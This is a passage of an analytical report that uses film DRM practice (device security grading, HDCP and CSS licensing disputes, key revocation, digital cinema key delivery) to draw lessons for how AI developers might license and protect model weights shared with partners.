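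A service can also change its limits. Android Authority (2026) reported in August that Netflix had begun to offer 4K in Chrome on Windows, where 4K had previously required Microsoft's Edge browser or Netflix's app. Fora Soft explains that Chrome can now use PlayReady SL3000 on Windows computers with suitable hardware. Viewers still need a screen that supports HDCP 2.2.

### A less valuable version

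Grading works for films partly because a service can offer a lower-resolution version to devices that don't qualify for UHD. If a film existed only in UHD, the service would have to turn away everyone with an L3 phone or lower its security standard for everybody. With a lower-resolution version available, it can keep its UHD requirements strict and still let those customers watch the whole film.

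Sending a lower-resolution version also limits what a successful attacker can steal. Rafi and colleagues note that researchers who recovered the secret at the root of L3's protection from an old phone could unlock only low-quality video. The SD file lacks the detail of the UHD file, and the SD key can't decrypt the UHD file.

Model weights could meet this condition reasonably well. A developer could give a partner with weaker security a smaller or older model, and a thief who stole it would not get the best model's weights. But the partner may be much less satisfied with the substitute than a viewer is with SD. A ministry that wants a frontier model to find software flaws that older models miss may have no use for an older one.

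### A new decision each time

Grading also depends on the server being able to change which keys it sends a device, because a device's security can get worse after it leaves the factory. For example, an owner who unlocks an Android phone's startup software to modify the system breaks the chain of checks that L1 requires. According to Fora Soft, the phone drops to L3 the next time it starts, so its next request should return only the L3 keys.

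Widevine can also rate how vulnerable a device is to known attacks. Axinom's customers can refuse any device whose rating is worse than a chosen limit, without waiting for the manufacturer to fix it. Neither Axinom nor Nagra sets a limit by default, so a service that never changes the setting would keep sending keys to a device with a critical flaw unless some other check stopped it.

How often the server makes this decision depends on how long each playback licence lasts. Under JW Player's default policies, licences last 48 hours, or 96 hours for the lowest-quality video. In Microsoft's example of a monthly subscription, the licence expires on the renewal date and the service issues a new one when the customer pays. Licences for films that customers buy outright would most likely have no expiry date, so a device that has stored one might not need to request another.

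Refusing content to a device protects the films it has not yet opened, which for a large streaming service include most of the catalogue and every future release. Refusal can't retrieve a film that someone has already copied in decrypted form.

A model partner, by contrast, may need only one file. Once it has decrypted the weights and loaded them onto its servers, it could run the model for months without another request. The developer could require the partner's machines to request a new key every few days or at each restart, and could deny the request if the partner's security had weakened. Denying the key would stop a partner that had kept the weights inside the approved system, but not one that had already made its own decrypted copy.

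## What happened in court when licensees broke the rules?

Under the HDCP contract that Digital Content Protection revised in March 2024, a maker that materially breaks the compliance or robustness rules owes the licensor its profits on the faulty devices, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million. These are liquidated damages, which the parties set in the contract because they agree that nobody could estimate the real loss from a breach.

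Suppose a manufacturer earns $4 on each television. If it sells 100,000 sets that expose the decrypted film, it makes $400,000 and owes the $1 million minimum. If it sells five million, it makes $20 million and owes $8 million, so it keeps $12 million. A series of related events counts as a single breach, so repeating one mistake across ten television models may not increase the amount owed. With a few exceptions, including gross negligence and wilful misconduct, the licensor can't also claim indirect losses.

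A breach is material if it has caused or would probably cause commercially significant harm to HDCP's users, or if it threatens HDCP's security. The licensor therefore doesn't have to wait for someone to exploit a weakness.

The licensor can also end the licence on thirty days' notice if the maker doesn't cure a breach within thirty days of a written notice. If the breach is incurable, termination takes effect as soon as the maker receives the notice. The maker must then stop using HDCP and can't sell its remaining stock, although most other departing licensees have ninety days to sell theirs. The licensor may not revoke keys merely because a product line breaks the rules, so sets already in people's homes keep working.

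Both the licensor and eligible film companies can ask a court for an injunction. American courts usually grant one only if money would be an inadequate remedy, so the maker agrees in advance that money may be inadequate. The film companies, as third-party beneficiaries, have narrower rights than the licensor. They can't claim damages, and the losing side pays the winner's legal costs only up to $1 million. They must consult the licensor before suing, but it can't stop them.

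Every licensee also accepts the jurisdiction of courts in New York, California and Oregon. A company with no office in those states must appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. These terms make a foreign maker easier to sue, though collecting money it keeps abroad could still require a foreign court's help.

### Kaleidescape's film server

DVD CCA spent almost eleven years enforcing the older CSS licence against Kaleidescape, a California company that built film servers for wealthy households. According to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy v. Kaleidescape* (2009), the system cost about $10,000 at the time of the first trial. An owner put a DVD into a reader, which stored an exact copy on a server. The owner could then watch the film in any room without the disc.

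Kaleidescape kept the copies encrypted and gave customers no way to move them elsewhere. But the system could not distinguish a disc the customer had bought from one borrowed from a friend. Kaleidescape made buyers promise to import only their own DVDs, and an on-screen message reminded them each time.

Kaleidescape had foreseen trouble with the licence. In notes from July 2001, its founders discussed borrowed discs, and another memo contained a warning that a system that didn't use the physical disc for playback was "not going to cut it" with DVD CCA. The company could not check this before signing, because DVD CCA showed its technical specifications only to companies that had already signed. Kaleidescape signed, paid, and received a master key and three documents. Two covered the types of device it planned to build, and the third was the General Specifications.

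Kaleidescape shipped its first systems to dealers in August 2003. That December, DVD CCA demanded that the company stop making and selling them until it had changed the design. They met in January 2004 but did not resolve the dispute, and DVD CCA sued on 7 December 2004. DVD CCA's lawyer, in a statement quoted in Princeton CITP's *DVD-CCA Sues to Suppress Kaleidescape Product*, accused the company of building a system for "the wholesale copying of protected DVDs".

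DVD CCA relied on two passages in the General Specifications. In its first trial brief, Kaleidescape accepted that this document was part of the licence and argued that nothing in it prohibited the product. On 20 March 2007, as the witnesses were about to testify, the company filed a second brief, arguing instead that the General Specifications did not bind it at all because the signed agreement never mentioned them by name.

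Judge Leslie Nichols agreed, adding that the document's terms were too indefinite to enforce and that DVD CCA had shown no irreparable harm. Because DVD CCA had already dropped its claim for damages, the court had no remedy to grant. Nichols never decided whether the product broke the rules, although Residential Systems' *What Kaleidescape's DVD CCA Lawsuit Settlement Means to Dealers* and Kaleidescape's founder both described the ruling as a finding of "full compliance".

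The appeal court reversed the judgment on 12 August 2009. Kaleidescape had promised to follow specifications that it would see only after signing, and the General Specifications came in the same package as the two documents it accepted. In June 2003, before the dispute, its chief technology officer wrote a memo that treated all three as part of the specifications. The licence was a take-it-or-leave-it contract, but the court held that such contracts are enforceable if their terms fall within the signer's reasonable expectations. Kaleidescape's early notes showed that it had expected something like a requirement to keep the disc in the machine.

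The appeal court also disagreed with Nichols about harm. DVD CCA's witnesses had testified that if breaches went unanswered, studios would lose confidence in CSS and release fewer films on DVD, or release them later. Nichols pointed out that none of this had happened in the years since the dispute began. The appeal court replied that DVD CCA had been suing throughout those years, so the breach had not gone unanswered. It said that if Kaleidescape had broken the licence, the trial court should enforce the clause in which Kaleidescape had agreed that a breach would cause irreparable harm, unless money would have been an adequate remedy.

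One appeal judge, Conrad Rushing, doubted that Kaleidescape's server made much difference to piracy. The server made one copy of a DVD and kept it, whereas a computer costing less than $400 could copy the DVD with free software and burn any number of unprotected discs. His colleagues thought unlicensed copying tools were irrelevant because their makers had made no promises to DVD CCA. Both observations seem right. The suit could do little to reduce copying, but it could show other licensees that DVD CCA would enforce its contract.

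The case went back for a second trial, and on 8 March 2012 Judge William Monahan found a breach and issued a permanent injunction. The court held that money could not adequately remedy the harm, according to *DVD CCA v. Kaleidescape* by Compass Lexecon, which supplied DVD CCA's expert witness. Michael Malcolm, Kaleidescape's founder, said DVD CCA had admitted in writing that the product had not harmed DVD CCA or any studio. In an interview for Sciacca's *Kaleidescape Verdict* (2012), he said the order required new systems to read the keys from the physical disc every time they played a film.

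Kaleidescape appealed the next day and asked Monahan to suspend the injunction during the appeal. He refused, seeing no public benefit in letting the company "continue in its breach", according to Home Media Magazine's *Judge Denies Kaleidescape DVD Movie Storage Case*. But the appeal court suspended the injunction on 20 July 2012, as Residential Systems reported, and Kaleidescape went on selling the same product.

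The two sides settled in June 2014. Kaleidescape dropped its appeal, and the injunction took effect on 30 November. Systems sold after that date could not import CSS-protected DVDs. Systems sold earlier still could, and the company could keep repairing and upgrading them for its thousands of existing customers.

By then, being able to copy DVDs was worth less to Kaleidescape. According to Malcolm, DVD sales fell 58% over the five years to 2012, and the company was building a download store that needed the studios' films. Its chief executive, Cheena Srinivasan, said the settlement would help it expand its relationships with the studios. Kaleidescape may have given up copying DVDs partly to get films for the store.

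### What the vague drafting cost

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and negotiation | December 2003 to December 2004 | 1 year |
| Suit to first judgment | December 2004 to March 2007 | 2 years 3 months |
| First appeal | March 2007 to August 2009 | 2 years 5 months |
| Return to the trial court | August 2009 to March 2012 | 2 years 7 months |
| Second appeal, settlement and final sales | March 2012 to November 2014 | 2 years 8 months |

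Poor drafting accounts for much of the five years between the 2007 and 2012 judgments. DVD CCA's order form listed seven technical documents but left out the General Specifications. John Hoy, DVD CCA's president, explained that the form listed optional documents, and that everyone who ordered one received the General Specifications automatically. A single line in the signed agreement would have prevented the argument over whether the license included them. Kaleidescape might still have appealed a loss in 2007, but the courts would have been considering whether its product complied.

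The rules themselves were unclear. One of the two passages stated that CSS "is intended to prevent casual users from the unauthorized copying" of DVDs. Kaleidescape's expert called this "informative" text, which explains a rule's purpose, rather than "normative" text, which tells an engineer what to do. Rushing agreed, and asked who counted as a casual user and what counted as an unauthorised copy.

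The other passage described how a player reads keys from hidden areas of the disc and then unscrambles the film. DVD CCA read this as requiring the disc to be present. But the passage covered only two types of playback device, and Kaleidescape's expert testified that the company's system was neither. The HDCP licence is much clearer, since it forbids a television to copy the film.

Kaleidescape could not easily have cleared up these doubts beforehand. Its witnesses testified that they could not get DVD CCA's help in interpreting the licence. In *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that DVD CCA gave applicants no legal advice on compliance and had about 300 licensees. A developer with a few dozen model partners could show each one the full rules and answer its questions before anyone signed.

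### RealNetworks and the three-day launch

RealNetworks signed the CSS licence in August 2007 and paid about $30,000. Its copying program, RealDVD, stored films on a computer's hard drive and played them from there. RealDVD went on sale for $30 on 30 September 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *RealNetworks, Hollywood studios sue each other over DVD copying software* (2008). That day, RealNetworks asked a court to declare the product lawful, and the studios asked another court to ban it.

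After a hearing on 3 October, the court issued a temporary order against RealDVD. The parties agreed to extend it until Judge Marilyn Patel could consider a longer ban. She granted the ban on 11 August 2009, the day before the appeal court ruled against Kaleidescape.

RealNetworks argued that it had complied with the licence because it added its own encryption to the copies. Patel found the extra encryption irrelevant because the contract concerned CSS. RealDVD's copies played without the CSS step in which a player and a disc drive authenticate each other. She also treated the technical documents delivered after signing as part of the contract.

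Unlike Kaleidescape, RealNetworks also faced a claim under the DMCA, the American law against circumventing copy protection. It argued that CSS no longer controlled access to films, since hackers had put its keys on the internet. According to Loeb & Loeb, the court judged CSS by its effect on an average consumer and held that it still controlled access. The licence did not protect RealNetworks either, because it did not allow copying films. RealNetworks had also written software to get past two other protections, ARccOS and RipGuard, which put deliberate errors on a disc to obstruct copying.

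The statute made an injunction easier to obtain. Patel thought the studios would probably win their circumvention claims, so she presumed irreparable harm. But she also presumed it for the contract claim, relying on the clause that Nichols had set aside in 2007. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that she barely mentioned the Kaleidescape case.

The law was only one reason the RealDVD case moved faster than the Kaleidescape case. The studios sued on the day RealDVD went on sale, while DVD CCA sued Kaleidescape sixteen months after its first shipments. A $30 program that could run on millions of computers was also a more urgent threat than a $10,000 server.

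### Chips for unlicensed players

Some manufacturers avoided the CSS rules by never signing the licence. They still needed chips that could unscramble a DVD, and the companies that made those chips were licensees. The licence allowed chip makers to sell only to other licensees, because an unlicensed manufacturer had no contractual duty to protect the film.

The studios enforced this restriction through their trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), which sued ESS Technology in April 2004 over chips sold to unlicensed manufacturers. Pinsent Masons' *Movie industry sues over DVD chips* reports an injunction against ESS that July and further suits against Sigma Designs and MediaTek. ESS later settled and agreed to sell only to licensees, according to Pinsent Masons' *Movie industry settles DVD chips case*.

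In December 2005 the studios sued two Taiwanese companies, Cheertek and Sunplus. Widescreen Review's *Motion Picture Industry Takes Action To Stop Chip Manufacturers* (2005) explains that the MPAA's testing laboratory had found their chips in players that lacked security features. Four earlier suits against chip makers had all ended in injunctions. CDRinfo's *Court Orders DVD Chip Makers to License CSS Protection* (2006) reports that Sunplus, the world's second-largest maker of DVD chips, accepted an injunction in April 2006, which put every major manufacturer under a court order to follow the licence.

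These suits gave the studios some control over companies that had not signed the licence. An unlicensed manufacturer in a country where the studios had little hope of suing would still struggle to build a player if no major supplier would sell it a chip. But the injunctions applied only to future sales, not to players already in people's homes, and a chip maker ordered to obey the licence it had signed lost little except its unlicensed customers.

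Players with hidden menus for switching off region codes were a harder case. Owners could typically open these menus by entering a sequence on the remote control. Some of the players in the chip suits may have had such menus, but Digital Lifestyles reported only that the players lacked the full range of DRM features, and the MPAA's 2005 announcement did not list the missing features. Anderson's account, in which every vendor wanted to sell the second most insecure player, suggests that makers expected studios to pursue only the worst offenders.

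Studios also had less reason to pursue a menu that switched off the region code than a machine that copied discs. Someone who used the menu could watch an imported disc but still had to obtain it. The studio might lose control over release dates and prices in different countries, but the menu did not create an unprotected copy of the film.

### A suit over royalties

HDMI LA licenses HDMI, the interface that carries picture and sound between devices, and has more than 2,100 licensees. HDCP has a different licensor. HDMI LA's recent case against the chip maker Availink shows how differently a licence dispute can go when the licensor mainly wants to be paid.

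HDMI LA terminated Availink's licence for breach after about three years, but Availink kept using the HDMI specification without paying. HDMI LA sued in 2022, and Availink responded that the licence violated antitrust law. On 31 December 2025 the court rejected that argument and ruled that Availink owed royalties on chips sold to unlicensed companies. According to Constantine Cannon (2026), the law firm that represented HDMI LA, Availink agreed to a $14 million judgment a week before the trial on damages, and signed a new licence.

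Availink agreed to pay $6 million more than the maximum liquidated damages an HDCP licensee can owe for a security breach, though nobody had accused it of exposing films. The comparison is rough, since the contracts are different and Availink had years of unpaid fees. The case is more useful as evidence about termination, because Availink already had the specification and ending its licence did not stop it making chips. A partner that had copied a model's weights could also ignore a termination notice.

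### How far the courts could reach

| Licensee | Alleged breach | Time from suit to first ruling against the licensee |
|---|---|---|
| RealNetworks | Software that copied DVDs | A few days |
| ESS Technology | Chips sold to unlicensed makers | About 3 months |
| Sunplus | Chips sold to unlicensed makers | About 4 months |
| Availink | Unpaid royalties and use after termination | About 3 years |
| Kaleidescape | Server that copied DVDs | Nearly 5 years to the appeal ruling, and over 7 to an injunction |

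The chip suits probably moved quickly because the rule was clear. The studios had to show that a company had sold chips to a buyer with no licence, and they could do so by opening a player and checking who had made it. ESS's lawyers had no phrase as open to dispute as "casual users", which Kaleidescape's lawyers could argue about for years.

All five companies had signed a licence and were established businesses with products to sell, which gave them reasons to obey a court and often to settle. Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often licensees break the rules, because the public may never hear of a fault that a maker fixes within thirty days of a warning letter.

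The breaches in these suits were also fairly easy to see. Kaleidescape and RealNetworks advertised the feature that got them sued, and the MPAA could buy the players containing ESS's and Sunplus's chips. None of the five disputes was about whether a licensed product was hard enough to break into. To win such a case under the HDCP rules, a licensor would have to prove that an attacker with professional tools could defeat the protection without much difficulty, and the maker could call its own expert to disagree. A developer would face the same argument with a model partner whose security was poor but had not yet failed. The developer would have a stronger case if the contract listed specific duties, such as keeping decrypted weights off a particular network, because it could prove a breach of those without staging an attack.

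## Could trust be withdrawn from devices already sold?

A court can order a company to stop selling a faulty player, but the players already in people's homes keep working. To reach those, a licensor needs revocation, which makes discs or key servers stop accepting a particular key or certificate.

How revocation works depends on where the device gets its keys. A key server can deny keys to a streaming device whose certificate is on the server's revocation list. For Blu-ray players, AACS LA can prepare the block of encrypted keys on each new disc so that a revoked player can't use it. The player can still decrypt discs made before it was revoked.

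On a computer, even the older discs may stop playing. The disc drive and the playback software are separate products that check each other's certificates. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012) specifies that discs also carry lists of revoked software and drives, and that the drive stores the software list in its own memory. Once a new disc has updated that list, the drive can refuse the revoked software whichever disc is inside.

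HDCP revocation also depends on film companies distributing the licensor's list of revoked keys with their films, so that a player can recognise a revoked television at the other end of the cable. The HDCP licence doesn't require the player to do anything in particular when it finds one, and leaves that to the licences for the player's other protection technologies.

### When HDCP permits revocation

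Digital Content Protection may revoke a set of device keys if someone has cloned it and the same keys appear in more than one device. It may also revoke keys that have leaked through theft, loss or a breach of contract, and keys that a court, the US National Security Agency or another competent authority orders it to revoke.

The HDCP licensor is not allowed to revoke keys on the grounds that a product line breaks the rules. A general break of HDCP by outsiders, such as the 2010 master key leak, doesn't allow it to revoke devices either, unless someone has also cloned or leaked those devices' own keys.

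These limits fit the way HDCP issues keys. Each device should have its own set, so revoking one set normally disables one device, ideally one used for piracy. Revoking the keys for a whole product line could disable a million televisions whose owners had done nothing wrong.

The maker can also contest a revocation. The licensor must give it at least fifteen business days' notice and state the grounds. The maker can respond with a sworn statement of facts that contradict those grounds, and the licensor then has fifteen days to drop the matter or declare a dispute. Either side has another thirty days to start arbitration, and other interested companies then have twenty business days to join. The single arbitrator tries to decide within a month after that, and whoever wants the revocation must prove the grounds. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process takes about four months, and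 the keys normally remain valid throughout.

If waiting would cause "substantial and imminent harm", the licensor or an eligible film company can ask a court to allow the revocation before the arbitration ends. To grant the request, the court must find that the claimant can probably prove the grounds for revocation.

A maker gets no compensation for a justified revocation and very little for a mistaken one. If a court allows a revocation and the arbitrator later finds it was wrong, the licensor can either reverse it or pay for each affected device. The payment is the device's market value or $25, whichever is less, and the total can't exceed the annual fee the maker paid over the previous year. At the current fee of $15,000, the cap would cover 600 devices at $25 each.

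A maker that discovers a leak of its own keys can request revocation, but it must then cover the licensor's costs, including the cost of distributing the new revocation list. The licence separately obliges makers to report leaks, but these costs give a less honest maker a financial reason to keep quiet. A developer would do better not to charge its model partners for reporting a theft.

### Keys from Xing and WinDVD

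The first well-known leak involved CSS, the protection on DVDs. In October 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that removed the protection, after obtaining a key from a software player made by Xing. Each DVD carried many encrypted copies of its own key, one for each player key, so the licensor could leave Xing's copy off future discs. Xing's customers would then have needed an update to watch new films. But CSS was weak, and within weeks outsiders had worked out other companies' keys too. Revoking them all would have made new DVDs unplayable on much of the equipment people owned.

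AACS gave its licensor, AACS LA, a much better means of revocation. In early 2007 hackers obtained keys from WinDVD, a software player sold by Corel. That April, AACS LA announced that it was revoking the keys. Corel released a free update and warned customers that without it their software would stop playing Blu-ray discs and rival HD DVDs. Most owners of stand-alone players didn't have to do anything, because their machines used different keys.

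The update restored service for WinDVD's customers, but it didn't end the copying. CCC's *Full AACSess*, a conference talk about Blu-ray protection, describes a "cat-and-mouse game" in which AACS LA revoked keys quickly and attackers kept finding new ones. Some of the new keys came from software updates, so at least some of the leaks came from companies that were trying to stay secure.

### Updates with a deadline

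A licensor can avoid cutting off most users by distributing new software first and revoking the old version later. According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, content owners can refuse to serve PlayReady clients that have not recently upgraded. Widevine takes a similar approach with the module that decrypts films in desktop browsers, and Axinom's *DRM Announcements* lists the dates of four such updates.

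| New module first reaches ordinary Chrome users | Widevine revokes all older modules | Time to update |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2022 | 6 December 2022 | 42 days |
| 14 August 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 78 days |
| 4 February 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 85 days |
| 28 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 84 days |

Most people would never have noticed the 2024 revocation, since most browsers update themselves. But people with Windows 7 or 8, which Chrome no longer supported, couldn't install the new decryption module (CDM). A service that wanted to keep them as customers had to override the revocation and accept "the risk of losing content to a known vulnerable CDM".

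Security in this system therefore depends on the most lenient service as well as on Widevine. If nine services enforce a revocation and the tenth overrides it, an attacker can still use the old module to copy whatever the tenth service offers. Studios could forbid overrides in their contracts, but they also earn money from viewers with old computers.

In 2025 Widevine also stopped letting desktop browsers store playback licences for offline viewing. This improves security because a browser that must contact the server before each film can't keep playing from an old licence after revocation. But customers who downloaded films to watch on a plane lost that feature, even if their own computers were secure.

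Hardware is harder to replace than a browser module, and Widevine handles it on a different timetable. Since 2023 it has revoked individual devices daily but acted against whole device series only once a month. The monthly actions include "downgrades", which presumably lower a series' security level without cutting it off.

### A phone without updates

*WideLeak*, by Patat, Sabt and Fouque, tested whether ten streaming apps still trusted a device that they should probably refuse, a Nexus 5 Android phone released in 2013. The phone's last official system update was Android 6. It ran Widevine version 3.1.0 at L3, the lowest security level, while the current version in 2021 was 15.0.

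The researchers opened a valid account with each service and tried to play something. Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to set up Widevine on the phone, which the researchers took as evidence that it had been on a revocation list. The other seven, including Netflix, Amazon Prime Video and Hulu, accepted the phone. Widevine lets services ignore its revocations but recommends against it.

The researchers then obtained unprotected copies of films or programmes from six of the seven services, all except Amazon, which used its own protection on phones limited to L3. The copies played on a computer without an account. The services also gave every subscriber the same keys for a given title, so one weak phone was enough to unlock that title for anyone with the encrypted file.

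Grading limited the damage because the phone could obtain keys only for low-quality video, so the best copy was 960 by 540 pixels. Google treated the report as urgent and issued a patch, but a phone that no longer receives updates would not get it.

This test covered one phone and ten apps, so it provides little evidence of how many outdated devices were in use, but it shows that the services had a choice. Disney+ rejected the phone despite having more than 100 million installations, while Patat and colleagues concluded that many of the others cared more about reaching customers than about applying revocations.

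### Out-of-date PCs

Updates can take a long time even when a device's makers still provide them. The study SGX.Fail examined Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a trusted execution environment built into some PC processors. A computer with SGX can use remote attestation to show whether its protections are up to date. After someone finds a flaw, Intel issues a fix, but many computers regain their trusted status only after their owners install an update to the BIOS, the software that starts the computer. The motherboard or PC maker has to prepare that update for each product.

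In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured the delay by collecting every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searching them for fixes to six SGX flaws. They identified about 173,000 processor updates, of which roughly 5,300 were the first fix for one of these flaws on a particular product. They then calculated how long it took after a flaw was published for half of each manufacturer's products to have a fix. HP was fastest at 25 days, Lenovo was slowest at 125, and the median manufacturer took 52.

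The true delay was probably longer. The calculation assumed that every fixable product had received its fix by the end of the survey, and it counted only the time until the update appeared online. Owners still had to find and install the update, and many never do, because updating a BIOS is a manual job that can damage the computer if it goes wrong.

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC, and it relied on SGX to protect the disc keys. CyberLink could have refused keys to every machine that reported itself out of date, but many paying customers would then have had to update their BIOS before they could watch a film. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' summary, calls that requirement impractical. CyberLink's server kept issuing keys to outdated machines.

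The researchers used one such machine to obtain disc keys from CyberLink's server, then played an unmodified disc in different software on a computer without SGX. The hardware protection's status reports had shown that the machine was outdated, but CyberLink had chosen not to act on them.

The researchers recommended dividing PowerDVD's customers into small groups, each with different keys. If a copied film turned up, investigators could trace the leak to a group, and AACS LA could revoke that group's keys without disabling other customers' players. The same idea would suit model partners. If a cloud company used one certificate for all its data centres, the developer could not cut off a compromised site without cutting off the rest.

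Intel dropped SGX from its desktop processors starting with the 11th generation, so PCs with those processors couldn't play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, as gHacks reported in *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022). For a time, older PCs could still play the discs despite having a published security flaw. CyberLink decided that supporting the newer PCs was no longer feasible.

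### The CANAL+ set-top boxes

The best-documented recent case of delayed revocation involves Microsoft's PlayReady and CANAL+, a French pay-television group that also operates in Poland. Most of the account, including the reasons attributed to Microsoft, comes from Security Explorations, the research laboratory that found the problem.

In July and August 2022, the laboratory reported to Microsoft that it had compromised a set-top box used by CANAL+ and could obtain films from the company's on-demand library. Microsoft's security centre closed the case because the servers had not been broken into. In October, however, the PlayReady team contacted the researchers, confirmed an apparent violation of the compliance or robustness rules, and agreed that the box's certificate should count as compromised.

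Microsoft didn't revoke the box's group certificate at once. According to the researchers, the company planned to wait until the manufacturer, Advanced Digital Broadcast, had fixed the fault. Microsoft saw no sign of large-scale piracy or strong pressure from content owners. Because the certificate was shared, revoking it immediately would probably have cut off honest subscribers as well.

The researchers questioned how anyone could know that there was little piracy. The weakness had been open for more than four years, and CANAL+ did not watermark its films. I think they were right, because a licensor who can't trace copies can learn very little from a lack of evidence of piracy.

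Microsoft expected a fix in March 2023, but the problem continued after that date. In October 2023, media reports said that CANAL+ had permanently switched off its on-demand service for Polish subscribers with some models of set-top box, and that more models would follow. The stated reason was to improve the security of content on its devices. The researchers took this to be the company's fix, and noted that it required customers to change their boxes. In July 2024 the researchers could still obtain films from a library of more than 18,000.

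Microsoft revoked the certificate on 12 August 2024, about two years after the first report. The next day, Security Explorations posted *Microsoft PlayReady WMRMECC256 Key / root key issue (attack #5)* (2024) to a security mailing list, reporting that it had restored its access to the library in less than an hour by using an identity from a Windows PC.

CANAL+'s key server accepted that identity even though the service was meant for set-top boxes. PlayReady certificates for both kinds of device trace back to the same root, and by default the server did not check whether the customer was entitled to the film. Microsoft considered that check the service's job and told the researchers it couldn't manage authentication for several hundred licensees. The researchers called revocation "rather irrelevant" in such a system because hundreds of millions of Windows identities remained valid.

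Security Explorations reported in *PlayReady Activation protocol issues (weak auth / fake client identities)* (2025) that there was no apparent limit on how many new Windows identities someone could request, even for a computer that did not exist. A licensor that revokes such identities one by one will always have new ones left to revoke.

The failure came partly from using a list of forbidden devices, because a server with such a list accepts every valid certificate that nobody has reported. A streaming service with millions of customers can hardly avoid this, though CANAL+ could have accepted only its own models of box. A developer with a few dozen partners could go further and list every machine that is allowed to receive a key. A stolen identity from another company's server would then be useless because it would not be on the list.

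### SL3000 certificates on GitHub

In July 2025, the copyright and piracy news site TorrentFreak reported that someone had published PlayReady certificates on GitHub, including SL3000 certificates. A pirate who has a working SL3000 certificate and its private keys can make a computer pass for a secure television and request the best versions of films.

Microsoft sent GitHub a takedown notice for the leaked SL3000 certificates. The notice didn't mention the SL2000 certificates, which had also leaked and were still online when the article appeared. Another Microsoft notice to GitHub names a repository labelled "Playready-SL2000", so the company did pursue at least some SL2000 material. That notice describes the files as allowing "bad actors to pirate PlayReady protected content".

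A takedown makes the certificates harder to find, but it doesn't affect people who have already downloaded them. Only revocation, or a check by the streaming service, can stop the certificates from working. Microsoft did not immediately respond to TorrentFreak's questions about the leak, and it is unclear whether the company also revoked the certificates.

Amazon acted against the people using the certificates. TorrentFreak saw an email in which Amazon indefinitely suspended a Prime Video account for breaking the terms of use. Suspending accounts avoids punishing honest customers who own the same model of device, but Amazon has to distinguish the pirate's requests from everyone else's, and a suspended customer may be able to open another account.

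### Why licensors wait

These cases share an economic problem. When a licensor revokes a certificate, the films' owners get most of the benefit, while most of the harm falls on viewers, device makers and streaming services. A viewer whose television stops playing films will complain to the shop or the streaming service and may ask for a refund. A maker that fears losing a whole product line may prefer a different protection technology. The licensor needs all of these companies to keep using its system, so it has good reason to be slow to revoke.

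The benefit of withdrawing trust is also uncertain. An attacker who has another identity ready, as the researchers did in the CANAL+ case, loses an hour's work, while the owner of an affected box may have to replace it. For films, it can therefore be reasonable to wait for evidence of serious piracy before withdrawing trust, because people already copy many films in other ways and one more source may make little difference to sales.

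For model weights, waiting for proof that someone has exploited a weakness would be a mistake. A single theft can take the whole model, and that theft may be the first proof the developer gets.

The developer would therefore need to be able to withdraw access because a partner's security is inadequate, before anything has leaked. The HDCP licence denies its licensor this power. Four months of notice and arbitration would also be far too long if the keys stayed valid in the meantime. A fairer arrangement would let the developer suspend access immediately, then give the partner a quick hearing and real compensation if the suspension was unjustified. Without these protections, a partner might hesitate to build an important service on a model that the developer could switch off by mistake.

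The burden of a suspension would at least fall closer to the party responsible, because a cloud company can fix its own servers, while a television owner can't repair a flaw in a chip. The company's customers might still suffer, and if a ministry or hospital depended on the model, the developer could be as reluctant to act as Microsoft was. Letting the partner run a less capable model during a suspension would reduce that pressure, much as a Widevine downgrade lets the viewer keep watching at a lower resolution.

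### What stays lost

Revocation can't recover what an attacker has already decrypted. SGX.Fail gives an example in its other case study, the SECRET network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep its users' transactions private. Every participating machine held the same secret and derived the keys to all the transactions from it. The researchers registered a vulnerable server and obtained that secret.

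The network blocked vulnerable machines and moved to a new secret, which protected later transactions, but no update could make exposed transactions private again. The flaw had been public since August 2022, so somebody else could have obtained the old secret too, and anyone could copy the old records. Van Schaik and colleagues concluded that users had to assume all their earlier transactions were exposed.

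Stolen weights would be in the same position, since the thief's copy would still run after the developer had replaced every key. Newer models would gradually reduce that copy's commercial value, as new releases do with an old film, but it would keep its abilities. A model that could help someone break into a hospital's network could still do so, at least until the hospital had fixed the flaws the model could find.

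## How do studios treat partners who hold whole films?

Before a film is released for home viewing, sound studios mix it, translation companies subtitle it and cinemas show it. Each of these businesses may hold the entire film on its own premises, as a model partner would hold the weights. Film studios know who these businesses are, and the businesses have contracts they could lose. The way film studios treat them should therefore be a better guide to licensing weights than the way they treat television makers.

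Partners hold films in different forms. A cinema stores an encrypted copy that only a sealed machine can open, while a post-production firm usually has to open the film to work on it.

### A key for one screen and one fortnight

Six Hollywood studios formed Digital Cinema Initiatives (DCI) in 2002 and published the first version of its specification in July 2005, according to Cinepedia's *DCI and SMPTE*. The world has about 150,000 cinema screens, few enough to manage as a closed system, according to Cinepedia's *The Trust Model*.

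A distributor encrypts a film once and sends the same package to every cinema. The studios' *Digital Cinema System Specification* (Digital Cinema Initiatives, 2018) calls such a package "purpose neutral and safe" because, like a streamed film, it is useless without a key. To open it, a cinema needs a media block, a sealed computer that decrypts the film and sends it to the projector.

Suppose a distributor books a film into screen 4 of a cinema from 5 to 18 June. It sends the cinema the package and a key message that only the media block in screen 4 can open. If the manager moves the film to screen 5, it won't play until the distributor sends another key. From 19 June, it won't play in screen 4 either. The manager can't get around this by turning the clock back. Cinepedia's *Media Block* explains that the media block has its own tamper-proof clock with a battery. DCI also limits how far anyone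 may adjust that clock in a year.

The key message can also list other devices, such as the projector, that the distributor trusts for the showing. The current standard for these messages, from the engineering society SMPTE (2023), keeps both this list and the time window. The media block checks all the conditions itself, so the cinema needs no permanent connection to the distributor.

A media block must erase its keys if someone breaks into it, even while it is in storage. A unit that relies on a battery to detect tampering must destroy its secrets before the battery runs out. DCI also forbids makers from relying on software to protect keys or decrypted film, so a design like Widevine's L3 would not comply. A technician may replace a whole media block but may not open one in the cinema, and any unit that the maker opens for repair needs a new key pair and certificate.

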